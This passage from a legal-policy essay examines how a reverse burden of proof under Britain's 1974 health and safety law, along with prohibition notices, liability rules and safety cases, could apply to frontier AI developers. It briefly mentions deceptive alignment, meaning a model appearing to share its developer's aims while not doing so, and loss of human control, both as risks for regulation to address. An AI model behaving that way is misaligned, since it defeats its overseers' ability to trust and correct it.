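HSE can approve codes only for the general duties in sections 2 to 7 of the Act and for certain other health and safety laws. A separate statute on catastrophic AI harm would need its own power to approve codes.

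### What could count as good practice for AI

HSE does not appear to have approved any code for frontier models. A court in late 2026 would therefore have to look at what developers have promised and what other governments require.

The most detailed promises are in developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These generally set out which dangerous abilities the company tests for, which results would cause concern, and what safeguards it would then apply. The frameworks contain real safety measures, but each company writes its own framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes developers' freedom to revise their commitments at will. A safeguard might qualify as established practice if every framework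 includes it, but if only one does, it is better evidence of what is possible.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a common standard. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, would be of much use in a trial about a catastrophe. Developers that sign it agree to assess four kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They also agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The chapter describes safeguards such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, filtering requests and answers, and releasing a model in stages.

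Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But under the EU's AI Act, a developer of these models that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show that it complies by other adequate means. Section 17 works in much the same way, but in a criminal trial rather than in dealings with a regulator.

The three American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes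 it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

None of these laws specifies how strong a filter must be or how much risk is too much. ARI points out that state laws requiring a published framework do not guarantee that the framework is adequate. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promised safeguard is binding there until the developer changes the promise. An audit can check whether a developer followed its framework, but a developer that promised little could pass.

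A British prosecutor could use all this material, though some of it would carry more weight than the rest. The EU code would help show that a type of safeguard was widely accepted, and a company's framework would help show what that company thought necessary. The published reports would mainly help prove what the developer knew.

### Anthropic's delay

One company can also change the evidence by taking a precaution that others say is impracticable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its trained parameters from theft, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,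 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Suppose a rival of Anthropic starts training a model in February 2027 with poor security, thieves steal the model, and somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. At trial, the rival says that no company in such a competitive industry could have stopped for six weeks to improve its security. The prosecutor could answer that Anthropic did, and use that as evidence that stopping was possible. Amodei describes part of Anthropic's strategy as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible".

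It would be weaker evidence that the delay was *reasonably* practicable. Anthropic's decision reflected the state of its own security, and a rival with better security might have gained little from waiting. Amodei also called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rival would quote that to show how much it stood to lose.

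The defence might also cite *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But the delay was meant to make the model safer, and that estimate does not measure how much safer it became.

How much the rival would lose by delaying would also depend on what Anthropic had done. A company that stops alone for six weeks may lose six weeks to every competitor, but if Anthropic stops for the same six weeks, the company falls no further behind Anthropic, though it may still fall behind others. Each company that delays therefore means the remaining ones would lose less ground by doing the same.

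The pause on general release could be more damaging to a rival, because it concerns a particular safeguard. If a leading developer thought its filters were too weak for general release, a rival that released a similarly capable model with weaker filters would have to explain why it thought its own were good enough.

One company's decision is not an industry standard. In a 1984 case that the judges in *Baker* relied on, Mr Justice Mustill said courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". HSE would probably call Anthropic's delay best practice. That could change quickly if other developers did the same. Suppose that in March one developer publishes a filter design that blocks most known attacks, and by September four of the five leading developers use it. The fifth could fairly say in April that it was still testing the design, but by October it would need a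 good reason for not having adopted it.

The courts might give a developer a long time to adopt a newly established safeguard. In *Baker* the trial judge gave employers two years to introduce ear protectors, and the Supreme Court restored that period after the Court of Appeal had cut it to six to nine months. Two years is long enough for a frontier developer to release several generations of models, so each one could be out of date before the law required the safeguard it lacked. A legislature would do better to set a short period itself, or to require developers to adopt an established safeguard before their next major release.

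### Whether a low standard would shelter everyone

*Baker* shows that an accepted standard can protect companies for years despite a known risk. The 90-decibel noise limit lasted about 17 years, although the 1972 code itself said that the limit did not remove all risk. *Case Comment* (Woods, 2011) argues that the ruling effectively ended claims over noise between 85 and 90 decibels from 1978 to 1989. That is broadly right, except for companies that knew more than the average. The ruling even protected Guy Warwick, a small clothing company that had never measured its noise and where nobody seems to have heard of the code.

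In 1963, a government committee warned that if Parliament set minimum standards too early, businesses would assume that meeting them was enough, even where serious hazards remained.

The danger may be greater in AI because so few companies lead the industry. Five companies can watch each other closely, and each can reasonably fear losing customers to the other four if it adopts a stricter safeguard. OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

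Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. If he is right, a jury that compared a developer with its most careful competitor would still be setting the standard too low.

The best protection against this is the reverse onus itself, provided that the court treats common practice only as evidence. A developer could not then meet its burden just by showing that nobody used a better safeguard. Differences between companies would also help the prosecutor. In FAR.AI's comparison, two leading models were far harder to jailbreak than two others. The makers of the weaker two would struggle to argue that stronger protection was impossible.

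An expert committee wrote the 1972 code from recent research, and the government published it. A court would have much less reason to let an AI developer rely on its own framework. For the same reason, the rule would become weaker if a government approved a code that the industry had largely drafted. ARI wants a regulator to set the minimum for American developers independently of industry custom. Under its plan, if a company demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the minimum at the next review, and no review could reduce the public's protection.

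An approved code should probably also say that compliance is strong evidence but not a complete defence. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei making a similar point about civil claims, that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability.

### Whether a developer would be safer not knowing

Pretty Polly's memo and Courtaulds' internal advice on ear protectors were sensible, but both became evidence that the companies knew enough to act. The trial judge admitted that it was "not attractive" for companies that took noise seriously to be worse off than those that did not. O'Leary concluded that employers might be well advised to avoid learning about risks.

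An AI developer could draw the same lesson, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to test less and promise less. If the company studies how its model might help a terrorist, the results may prove it knew of the danger. If it publishes an ambitious framework, a prosecutor can list the promises it broke. If Anthropic trains its next model without a delay, its November 2026 announcement would be the obvious document to put to its witnesses.

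*Baker* gives a partial answer, because an employer is responsible for what it ought to know as well as what it does know. That standard protected Guy Warwick only because the average employer of the time knew so little. Frontier developers, by contrast, all employ specialists and read each other's research, so a court could expect each of them to know roughly what the best informed one has published. A developer that stopped testing would gain little from not knowing about a danger that three competitors had already described.

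A developer could still benefit from not knowing about a danger specific to its own model, because the results of a test it did not run might have been the prosecutor's best evidence of a material risk.

Lord Mance's minority view could reduce the penalty for caution. He would have held a company to a higher standard if its research had uncovered new facts, but not merely because it had formed a stricter opinion than its competitors. Applied to AI, this would let a prosecutor rely on a developer's discovery that its model can help make a weapon, but not on the mere fact that the developer had once chosen to delay. The drawback is that companies' own judgements are sometimes the best evidence available. Courtaulds' lawyers and doctors had strongly recommended ear protectors, and it seems odd to tell a jury to ignore such advice.

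An approved code could deal with the problem more directly by requiring developers to test for specified dangerous abilities and give the results to a regulator. A company that skipped a test would then have broken the code, and section 17 could make the missing test count against it. The regulator could also add to the code a safeguard that one company had pioneered, so that the obligation fell on every developer and not mainly on that company. But a code can require tests only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the first company to notice a new danger would still have to decide whether to write it down.

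## What the rule can do before a catastrophe and not after it

A developer decides what to test and record before it releases a model, but a jury may not examine those decisions until years later. After a bad enough catastrophe, there may be no trial at all. Much of the value of a reverse burden of proof therefore depends on what it leads developers and inspectors to do before anyone is hurt.

### How long a prosecution takes

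A prosecutor does not have to wait for an injury, but the leading cases mostly began with a death, and they took a long time.

The nursing-home resident in *AH Ltd* died in 2015. The company and its director pleaded not guilty in April 2020, and their trial was due to start in October 2021, according to the Court of Appeal. They spent about two months of early 2021 disputing who had to prove reasonable practicability, although the House of Lords had already approved the answer in *Chargot*. Shaun Riley, whose death led to that case, died in 2003, and the judgment came on 10 December 2008, according to CMS.

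Frontier developers release new models every few months. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude 3 as examples of frontier systems. Two and a half years later, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A trial that opened in December 2026 after a six-year delay would concern a model from 2020, when GPT-3 was the leading language model and ChatGPT did not exist.

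Such a late conviction would not protect anyone from the model involved, because its users would have moved on to other models. It could still affect how the company builds its next model. A case with no death to investigate might move faster. But HSE brought only 246 prosecutions across all industries in 2024/25 (Clancy and Curran, 2026, *2025's five most important UK health and safety prosecutions*), so few companies can expect one in any given year. An AI regulator with only a handful of developers to watch could make the threat of prosecution more credible.

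### Notices that can take effect at once

Inspectors have two faster powers under the 1974 Act. They can issue an improvement notice, which requires a business to fix a breach of the law by a set date, or a prohibition notice, which requires it to stop an activity until it has dealt with a danger. Ignoring either notice is an offence.

Section 22 of the Act gives inspectors a broad power to prohibit activities. An inspector who thinks an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice without alleging that anyone has broken the law. The notice can cover an activity that is only likely to happen, and it can take effect immediately.

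The High Court's *Wilcox v Survey Roofing Group Ltd* (2016) shows how quickly an inspector can stop work. An inspector arrived unannounced at a shop in Wrexham at about 9.15 am, when two contractors were about to start work on a roof with fragile skylights. He climbed a scaffold tower, read the company's written method of work and spoke by phone to its safety consultant. By 10.24 he had served a notice stopping the job.

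An inspector with the same power over AI could stop a company from releasing a model it had announced for the following week. A company could not avoid a notice by pausing voluntarily. After the Ladbroke Grove rail disaster, a court held that an inspector could prohibit train services on the route even though the trains had already stopped.

Immediately banning a model already in use could itself be dangerous. HSE's *Types of notice* says inspectors can defer a prohibition when stopping at once would create additional risks, for example in the middle of an industrial process. If hospitals relied on a model, an inspector might give them a few days to switch to another.

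A business can normally appeal against either notice within 21 days. Under section 24 of the Act, an appeal suspends an improvement notice until the case is over, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the employment tribunal hearing the appeal directs otherwise.

Suspension can last a long time. In *MWH UK Ltd v Wise* (2014), an engineering company received an improvement notice in November 2011 that gave it two months to train staff to assess asbestos surveys. It appealed three weeks later. The tribunal decided the appeal in December 2012, and the High Court ruled in February 2014. On that timetable, a developer that appealed against an order to strengthen its misuse filters could keep the weak ones for over a year, by which time it might have replaced the model.

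A prohibition notice puts the cost of delay on the developer. The roofing company appealed within two weeks, but the tribunal did not cancel the notice until December, nine and a half months after the inspector's visit. A developer losing £100 million of profit a month, as in the earlier invented example, would lose about £950 million over the same period. It would certainly ask the tribunal to suspend the notice in the meantime, and section 24 contains no test for deciding such a request.

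Most building firms can end a prohibition by fixing the problem. In *Reddish Demolition Ltd v Andrew Woodall*, decided by an employment tribunal in 2018, the inspector had seen a man sitting on a roof beam outside the guard rail of his lift. The company hired a cherry picker and resumed work the next day. An AI developer may not know how to fix the fault that worries the inspector, so the prohibition could last for months. That might be the right result if the danger is real, but it makes the inspector's judgement much more important.

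An AI model is also much harder to judge in an hour. The inspector in Wrexham could see the skylights, but an AI inspector would need access to unreleased models, people who know how to test them, and advance notice of releases. The Act's wording would have to change to cover catastrophes that do not begin with a risk of serious personal injury, such as the loss of a country's financial records.

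### Who has to prove what on appeal

Section 40 applies only to "proceedings for an offence". An appeal against a notice is not such a proceeding, so the section does not determine who must prove reasonable practicability.

The courts have adopted the criminal rule in these appeals anyway. *The first word in Enforcement Notices* (2016), by the barristers' chambers 2 Bedford Row, traces this to *Readmans v Leeds City Council* (1992), in which Mr Justice Roch said that the burden should be no different from that in a prosecution. The tribunal in *Reddish* took the same approach, under which the inspector must show a relevant risk and the employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable to avoid it.

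In *TMF Dordon Ltd v Mr A Nayar*, another tribunal described the burden differently, saying that the inspector had to show the alleged breaches of sections 2 and 3. A business breaches those sections only if it could reasonably have done more, so a lawyer could read the statement as putting the whole burden on the inspector. A new AI law should state who has to prove what on appeal rather than leave developers to argue about it.

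Weak evidence of danger is more useful for stopping a release than for punishing one, because an inspector has to prove the risk only on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt as in a criminal trial. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps novices with a typical task. That is too low for a jury but would be enough to persuade a tribunal. The inspector would still have to show that the help created a risk of serious injury.

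Another difference concerns later evidence. In 2015 the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew or ought to have known. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2018, in a case about corroded safety barriers on a North Sea oil installation. An inspector had reasonably thought the barriers dangerous and issued a notice, but laboratory tests later showed that they were sound. The court held that the tribunal could use those results to cancel the notice.

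This rule is attractive for AI because a developer facing a ban would have a strong reason to run the tests it had put off, and would have to run them while the model was off the market. But a tribunal might give too much weight to a few thousand clean trials, which are weak evidence about rare failures.

The Act does not settle whether an inspector can stop the release of a model that still poses a risk of serious injury after its developer has done everything reasonably practicable. The wording of section 22 allows it, because the inspector does not have to allege a breach, but the approach in *Readmans* and *Reddish* suggests that the developer should win its appeal. A legislature worried about catastrophes should probably state that the inspector can stop the release, since the worst case is a model whose danger nobody knows how to reduce.

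### Punishment after an irreversible catastrophe

If a notice does not stop the release and the catastrophe happens, the reverse onus can only help to convict the company, and no fine or prison sentence would undo the deaths. After a pandemic that killed a large part of the population, there might be no working court to hear the case, and after human extinction there would be nobody to bring it.

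In a smaller catastrophe the courts would survive, but the company might not have enough money to pay what they order. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that no single AI company could pay for a large enough disaster, and cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

The threat of a trial could still influence a company before a catastrophe, but how strongly depends on how much the company has to lose. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $3 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%. That reduction is worth $10 billion to society, more than three times the cost, so the law should require the precaution.

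The developer is worth $1 trillion and cannot lose more than that. Even if it expected to lose everything whenever a catastrophe happened, the precaution would save it 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If the chance of conviction after a catastrophe is 40%, the expected saving is $0.4 billion. If a reverse onus raises that chance to 90%, the expected saving rises to $0.9 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs.

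This calculation assumes that a developer that took the precaution would be just as likely to be convicted if the catastrophe happened anyway. But a reverse onus is supposed to spare a company that did all it reasonably could. If the precaution guaranteed an acquittal, the developer would avoid punishment in every catastrophe, including those the precaution failed to prevent. Its expected saving would then be based on the full 0.5% chance of a catastrophe, and would be $2 billion if the chance of convicting a careless developer is 40% and $4.5 billion if it is 90%. The reverse onus would then change the developer's decision.

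But a careful developer may also fail to persuade a jury, because the evidence about AI safeguards is so poor. Suppose moving the burden of proof also raises a careful developer's chance of conviction from 10% to 60%. The table compares the three cases.

| If the developer takes the precaution and the catastrophe still happens | Expected saving if the prosecutor has the burden | Expected saving if the developer has the burden |
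|---|---|---|
| Conviction is as likely as for a careless developer | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Acquittal is certain | $2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Conviction is less likely, at 10% or 60% | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion |

Only one of the six figures is more than the $3 billion cost. On these numbers, a reverse onus gives the developer enough reason to act only if it can be confident that acting would win the trial. This is a good argument for approved codes, from which a developer can learn in advance what a jury should accept.

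Even a saving of $4.5 billion is probably too high, because it assumes that a conviction would cost the company its entire value and that the catastrophe would otherwise leave that value untouched. If the disaster wiped out half of the company's value, through lost customers and a collapsing stock market, a conviction could take only the other half. The saving would then fall to $2.25 billion, which is again below the cost.

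The calculation also uses the true chance of a catastrophe, whereas a company acts on its own estimate. If a developer thinks the chance is a tenth of its true value, it will expect a tenth of the saving. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability could therefore leave AI development to the companies that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". They were writing about civil claims, but fines have the same problem.

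### What directors have to lose

Under section 37, directors and managers can be guilty of their company's offence. This looks like a useful deterrent, because a prison sentence does not depend on the company's wealth and the company cannot serve it for them.

The reverse onus applies to only part of such a case, because section 37 still requires the prosecutor to prove the director's consent, connivance or neglect. But the defence has to prove that the company could not reasonably have done more, so a director may go to prison even if the jury is unsure whether the company could reasonably have done more.

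Prosecutions of directors are rare. HSE brought 29 cases under section 37 in 2018/19 and won 23, according to the trade magazine SHP. Nine of those convicted received custodial sentences, some of them suspended, and the longest was 10 months. The director in *Chargot*, whose offence predated the power to imprison, paid a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs. *Health and Safety / Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that courts also gave some individuals custodial sentences in 2025.

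The maximum sentence of two years is small compared with the harm. Suppose a director in the invented example would certainly receive the maximum if the company were convicted. With a 90% chance of conviction, the precaution would reduce the director's average prison time by about 16 hours, or by a little over three days if it guaranteed an acquittal. With a 40% chance, the reduction would be about seven hours, or about a day and a half with a guaranteed acquittal.

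Nobody decides by averages alone. An executive may fear a criminal investigation far more than the average number of days in prison would suggest, and may care about the victims too. But the figures show why the sentence for a catastrophe is a weak threat when the catastrophe is unlikely. The threat of prosecution for exposing people to risk, before any catastrophe, could be stronger. With even a 5% chance of such a case, and the same 90% chance of conviction and two-year sentence, the director would face an average of 33 days in prison.

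Longer prison sentences would increase these figures, but they would also make it more unfair to imprison someone when the jury was not sure of their guilt. A legislature could reasonably keep the reverse burden for the company's fine and require the prosecutor to prove every part of the case against an individual who might go to prison.

### Punishing near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused a catastrophe but did not. Prosecution is more practical after a near miss than after a catastrophe because the courts still function and the company can still pay.

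Suppose the developer's carelessness creates a 20% chance of a near miss that the authorities discover. The fine is $20 billion, or 2% of the company's value, and taking the $3 billion precaution would guarantee an acquittal. If a careless developer has a 40% chance of conviction, the precaution saves $1.6 billion in expected fines, which is less than it costs. If the reverse onus raises that chance to 90%, the precaution saves $3.6 billion and is worth taking. The reverse onus changes the developer's decision here, even though the fine is a fiftieth of what the company could lose after a catastrophe, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

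The Act would allow such a fine, but few health and safety fines reach even £1 million. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the event nearly caused a catastrophe, which would be difficult for incidents like the Claude break-ins of 2026.

Heavy fines would also give developers a reason to hide near misses or not look for them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own test records, and it published what it found. If companies concealed half of their near misses, the expected saving in the example would fall from $3.6 billion to $1.8 billion, and the precaution would no longer pay for itself. To prevent this, the law would have to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more severely than the near miss. It could also reduce the fine for companies that reported promptly.

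### Records for a future defence

The reverse onus also gives a company a reason to record its tests and why it rejected any precautions. It has to make these records at the time, so the reverse onus can affect its behaviour years before a trial, or even if there is no trial.

Writing down the reasons may improve the decision. An engineer who has to explain in a signed document why the company will not spend another month on testing may find that the explanation is poor. An inspector with the investigative powers HSE already has could also read the document before release and serve a notice, which is a better use of it than showing it to a jury afterwards.

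Fear of liability can also discourage such records, so van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require them or treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states from an advocacy group, takes the first course. It would make developers keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against the developer. Section 40 would have much the same effect without such a provision. But six years might not be long enough for a criminal case. In *AH Ltd*, about six years passed between the death and the trial date, and an AI model could cause harm years after its release.

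### Making it easier for victims to sue

Civil liability, under which victims sue for compensation, is the main alternative for dealing with harm after it happens. Victims normally have to prove their case, but several recent laws and proposals make this easier, some by moving part of the burden of proof to the developer.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But the court must presume a defect in some cases, such as when the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or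 its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

These presumptions help connect the harm to a particular model, which section 40 leaves to the prosecutor. But they go less far in one respect, since the victim has to produce some evidence of a defect before the company has to answer. The directive also gives a company a defence if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can remove this defence in some cases. A developer that had missed an obscure fault could rely on the defence, but would have to prove it.

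The Future of Life Institute's product bill leaves the question of defect to existing state law and lists factors for courts to consider, such as whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. It reverses the burden of proof only when a developer blames somebody else's changes to its model. The developer must then prove that the changes were substantial and that they caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training to adapt a model, would not count as a substantial change.

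The Future of Life Institute's other bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been, a rule known as strict liability. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Strict liability would avoid most arguments about fault. No jury would have to decide whether another safeguard was reasonably practicable, so the uncertainty about AI safeguards would matter much less.

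Strict liability would work well for harms near those thresholds, because a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for a $50 billion disaster in full and would have a strong reason to prevent it. It would work less well for the $10 trillion catastrophe, and possibly worse than a reverse onus. The developer would have to pay whether or not it had taken the $3 billion precaution, so the precaution would save it at most the $1 billion calculated earlier. Under a fault-based rule, a careful company would at least have a chance of avoiding liability.

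### Getting around the limit on what a company can pay

To address this limit, Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

Suppose there are five developers worth $1 trillion each. The $3 billion precaution in the invented example would save each of them $1 billion, or $5 billion in total. No developer would spend $3 billion to save itself $1 billion, but its four rivals would have good reason to press it to take the precaution or to share the cost. Friedman expects companies in this position to monitor each other and share safety technology.

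Under shared liability, a careless company could bankrupt a careful rival, and a company that thought this likely would expect less protection from its own precautions. Computing power and revenue are also poor measures of care, because a large, cautious company would owe more than a small, reckless one. Shared liability can work only for compensation, because a criminal court could not convict one company for another's failure to prove its defence.

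Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. Courts could do this even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly.

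The aim is to collect the money for the catastrophe while the developer can still pay it. In the example, $9 trillion of the harm is beyond the developer's means, so the developer would normally ignore $9 billion of the benefit of reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If there is a 20% chance of a smaller incident that leads to a lawsuit, a court could charge a developer that left out the precaution an extra $45 billion after such an incident, which is an expected cost of $9 billion. Together with the $1 billion the developer already stood to save by taking the precaution, this equals the $10 billion that the precaution is worth to society.

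The arithmetic works only if the court can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If its estimate were ten times too high, it would charge $450 billion, almost half of the company's value, after an incident that might have hurt very few people. The method also fails if no smaller incident comes before the catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance could affect a company's behavior before any incident, because the company would pay its premium in advance. An insurer could charge more for a model with weak safeguards or refuse to cover it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums might influence companies more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit. But they also point out that insurers usually cap payouts and may be unable to price such a large and uncertain risk. A $10 trillion catastrophe would exceed any likely cap, so victims would still bear most of the loss.

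## Requiring proof of safety before release

Insurance and liability leave a developer free to release a model first and pay for any harm later. In industries where one accident could kill many people, British law also makes the company justify its precautions to a regulator in advance. Section 40 still applies if the company is later taken to court.

### Chemical plants and oil platforms

An explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 and killed 28 workers. Two years later, a runaway reaction at a plant in Seveso, Italy, contaminated a wide area with dioxin. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, trace today's controls to these accidents. After Flixborough, a committee of experts recommended identifying the dangerous sites, preventing major accidents at them and limiting the effects of any that happened. Its advice helped shape European law, which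 Britain implemented most recently through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH).

Under regulation 5, the operator of a site must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. It must also demonstrate this to the authority, which is HSE together with the environmental regulator. HSE applies the same tests to "all measures necessary" as to "reasonably practicable", so the operator must make much the same case to inspectors as section 40 would require it to make to a jury. At the most hazardous sites it does this in a written safety report, and the authority must prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient.

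Rushton and Finch think the safety case requirement added less to the law than it seems to. Businesses had been legally required to control these risks since 1974, and all but the smallest had been required to record their assessments since 1999. The new part was having to show their reasoning to a regulator. An operator can keep its safety case short if accepted good practice covers everything it does. A frontier AI developer would nearly always need a longer one, because so little accepted practice exists.

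The rule for oil and gas platforms is stricter. An operator may not run an offshore installation until the authority has accepted its safety case. This rule followed the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. An inspector has to find a danger before issuing a prohibition notice, but an offshore inspector who has doubts can withhold acceptance.

### How the two burdens fit together

Because both sets of regulations apply section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an operator may have to make its case twice. It must first persuade the regulator that the plant or platform is fit to run. After an accident, if a prosecutor proves the duty and the risk, the operator must persuade a jury that it could not reasonably have done more. Rushton and Finch describe operators under COMAH as being asked to "get their defence in first", since a good safety report should provide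 the basis for a defence at trial.

Suppose the law required a frontier developer to get a safety case accepted before releasing a model. If the regulator was not persuaded, the developer could not release the model, but it would not have committed an offence. If the regulator accepted the safety case and the model later helped someone kill thousands of people, the developer could show the jury what it had told the regulator and why the regulator agreed. This would help only if the developer had done what the safety case described. If the safety case described a filter that checked every request, and the developer had switched the filter off for its biggest customers to save money, the safety case would become some of the prosecutor's best evidence.

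Requiring proof of safety before release would also correct a weakness in section 40, which can reward a developer for not testing its model. A developer that needed permission to release would gain nothing by skipping tests, because it would have no evidence of safety to show the regulator.

Putting the burden of proof on the company is also fairer before release than in a criminal trial. A developer that fails to persuade a regulator loses sales for a while, but nobody gets a criminal record or goes to prison. A legislature could therefore reasonably require stronger evidence before release than section 40 requires in court.

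"All measures necessary" is not one of the three phrases that trigger section 40, so an AI law that copied that wording should state expressly that the reverse burden applies.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues proposed them for frontier AI, pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving vehicles. They admitted that it was unclear what a safety case for a frontier model would look like. The idea still spread quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and AISI's researchers drafted examples.

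Feakins and colleagues think this work uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method. Their main complaint is about timing. Engineers in older industries start a safety case when they start the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly start once the model exists, and use test results to argue that it is safe to deploy. They therefore give little attention to earlier choices, such as how much dangerous biology to leave in the training data.

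The timing of the proof matters under a test of reasonable practicability, because precautions can become more expensive as development goes on. Suppose that removing certain papers from the training data would prevent harm worth £10 million. This would cost £1 million before training but £200 million afterwards, because the developer would have to retrain the model. With a disproportion factor of 10, the law would require spending up to £100 million, so the developer would have to remove the papers before training but not afterwards. A developer that first thought about safety shortly before release could truthfully say that nothing more was reasonably practicable. To prevent this, the law could require a first version of the safety case before training begins.

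Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the reasoning. One draft cited evidence for its claim that a model posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. If the evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tasks, the developer still has to explain why those tasks resemble real attacks and why a more skilful user could not get better results.

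Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophic impact. It deals separately with weapons capability and with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but does not. For each danger it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is a better outline, but as an illustration it does not show that the controls would work for a real model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the numerical methods used elsewhere may not work well for systems this unpredictable. Their critique is convincing about what a safety case should cover, but it remains doubtful that anyone could write a persuasive one for the most dangerous models today.

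### The proposals of 2026

The main British proposal is the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. In the United States, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic published its own framework on 10 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines each provision of the OpenAI plan and contrasts the plan with Anthropic's. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises further legislation that Amodei outlined in late November. The table compares these plans with the offshore rule.

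| Rule or proposal | What the company must do | Standard | Who judges | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety case | Justify its precautions before operating | Reasonably practicable | Offshore regulator | It may not operate |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Provide evidence of safety before release | For government to set | Government, with independent checks | Government could restrict or halt deployment |
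| OpenAI's blueprint | Test for severe risks and submit to evaluation | Remaining risks "appropriately managed" | A federal testing body | It may release the model anyway |
| Anthropic's June framework | Undergo testing | Passing the tests | Federal government | Government can block or reverse the release |
| Amodei's November outline | Assess risks and submit to testing | No "unacceptable risk to the public" | Federal government, using its own or licensed testers | Government can block release, training or internal use |

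The committee's plan is the broadest. It describes ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of evidence before release and the lack of a power to stop deployment. AISI can examine a model before release only if the developer cooperates, and if the two disagree about whether the model is safe, nobody has to act. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That decision is missing from the 1974 Act, which leaves the limits of tolerable risk to HSE's policy.

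The committee also wants a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which a rule like section 40 could build on. If Parliament limited the duty to what was reasonably practicable and made a breach a crime, it could add a reverse burden in a single clause. The committee's summary does not call for these steps, and Parliament could just as easily enforce the duty through a regulator or civil claims.

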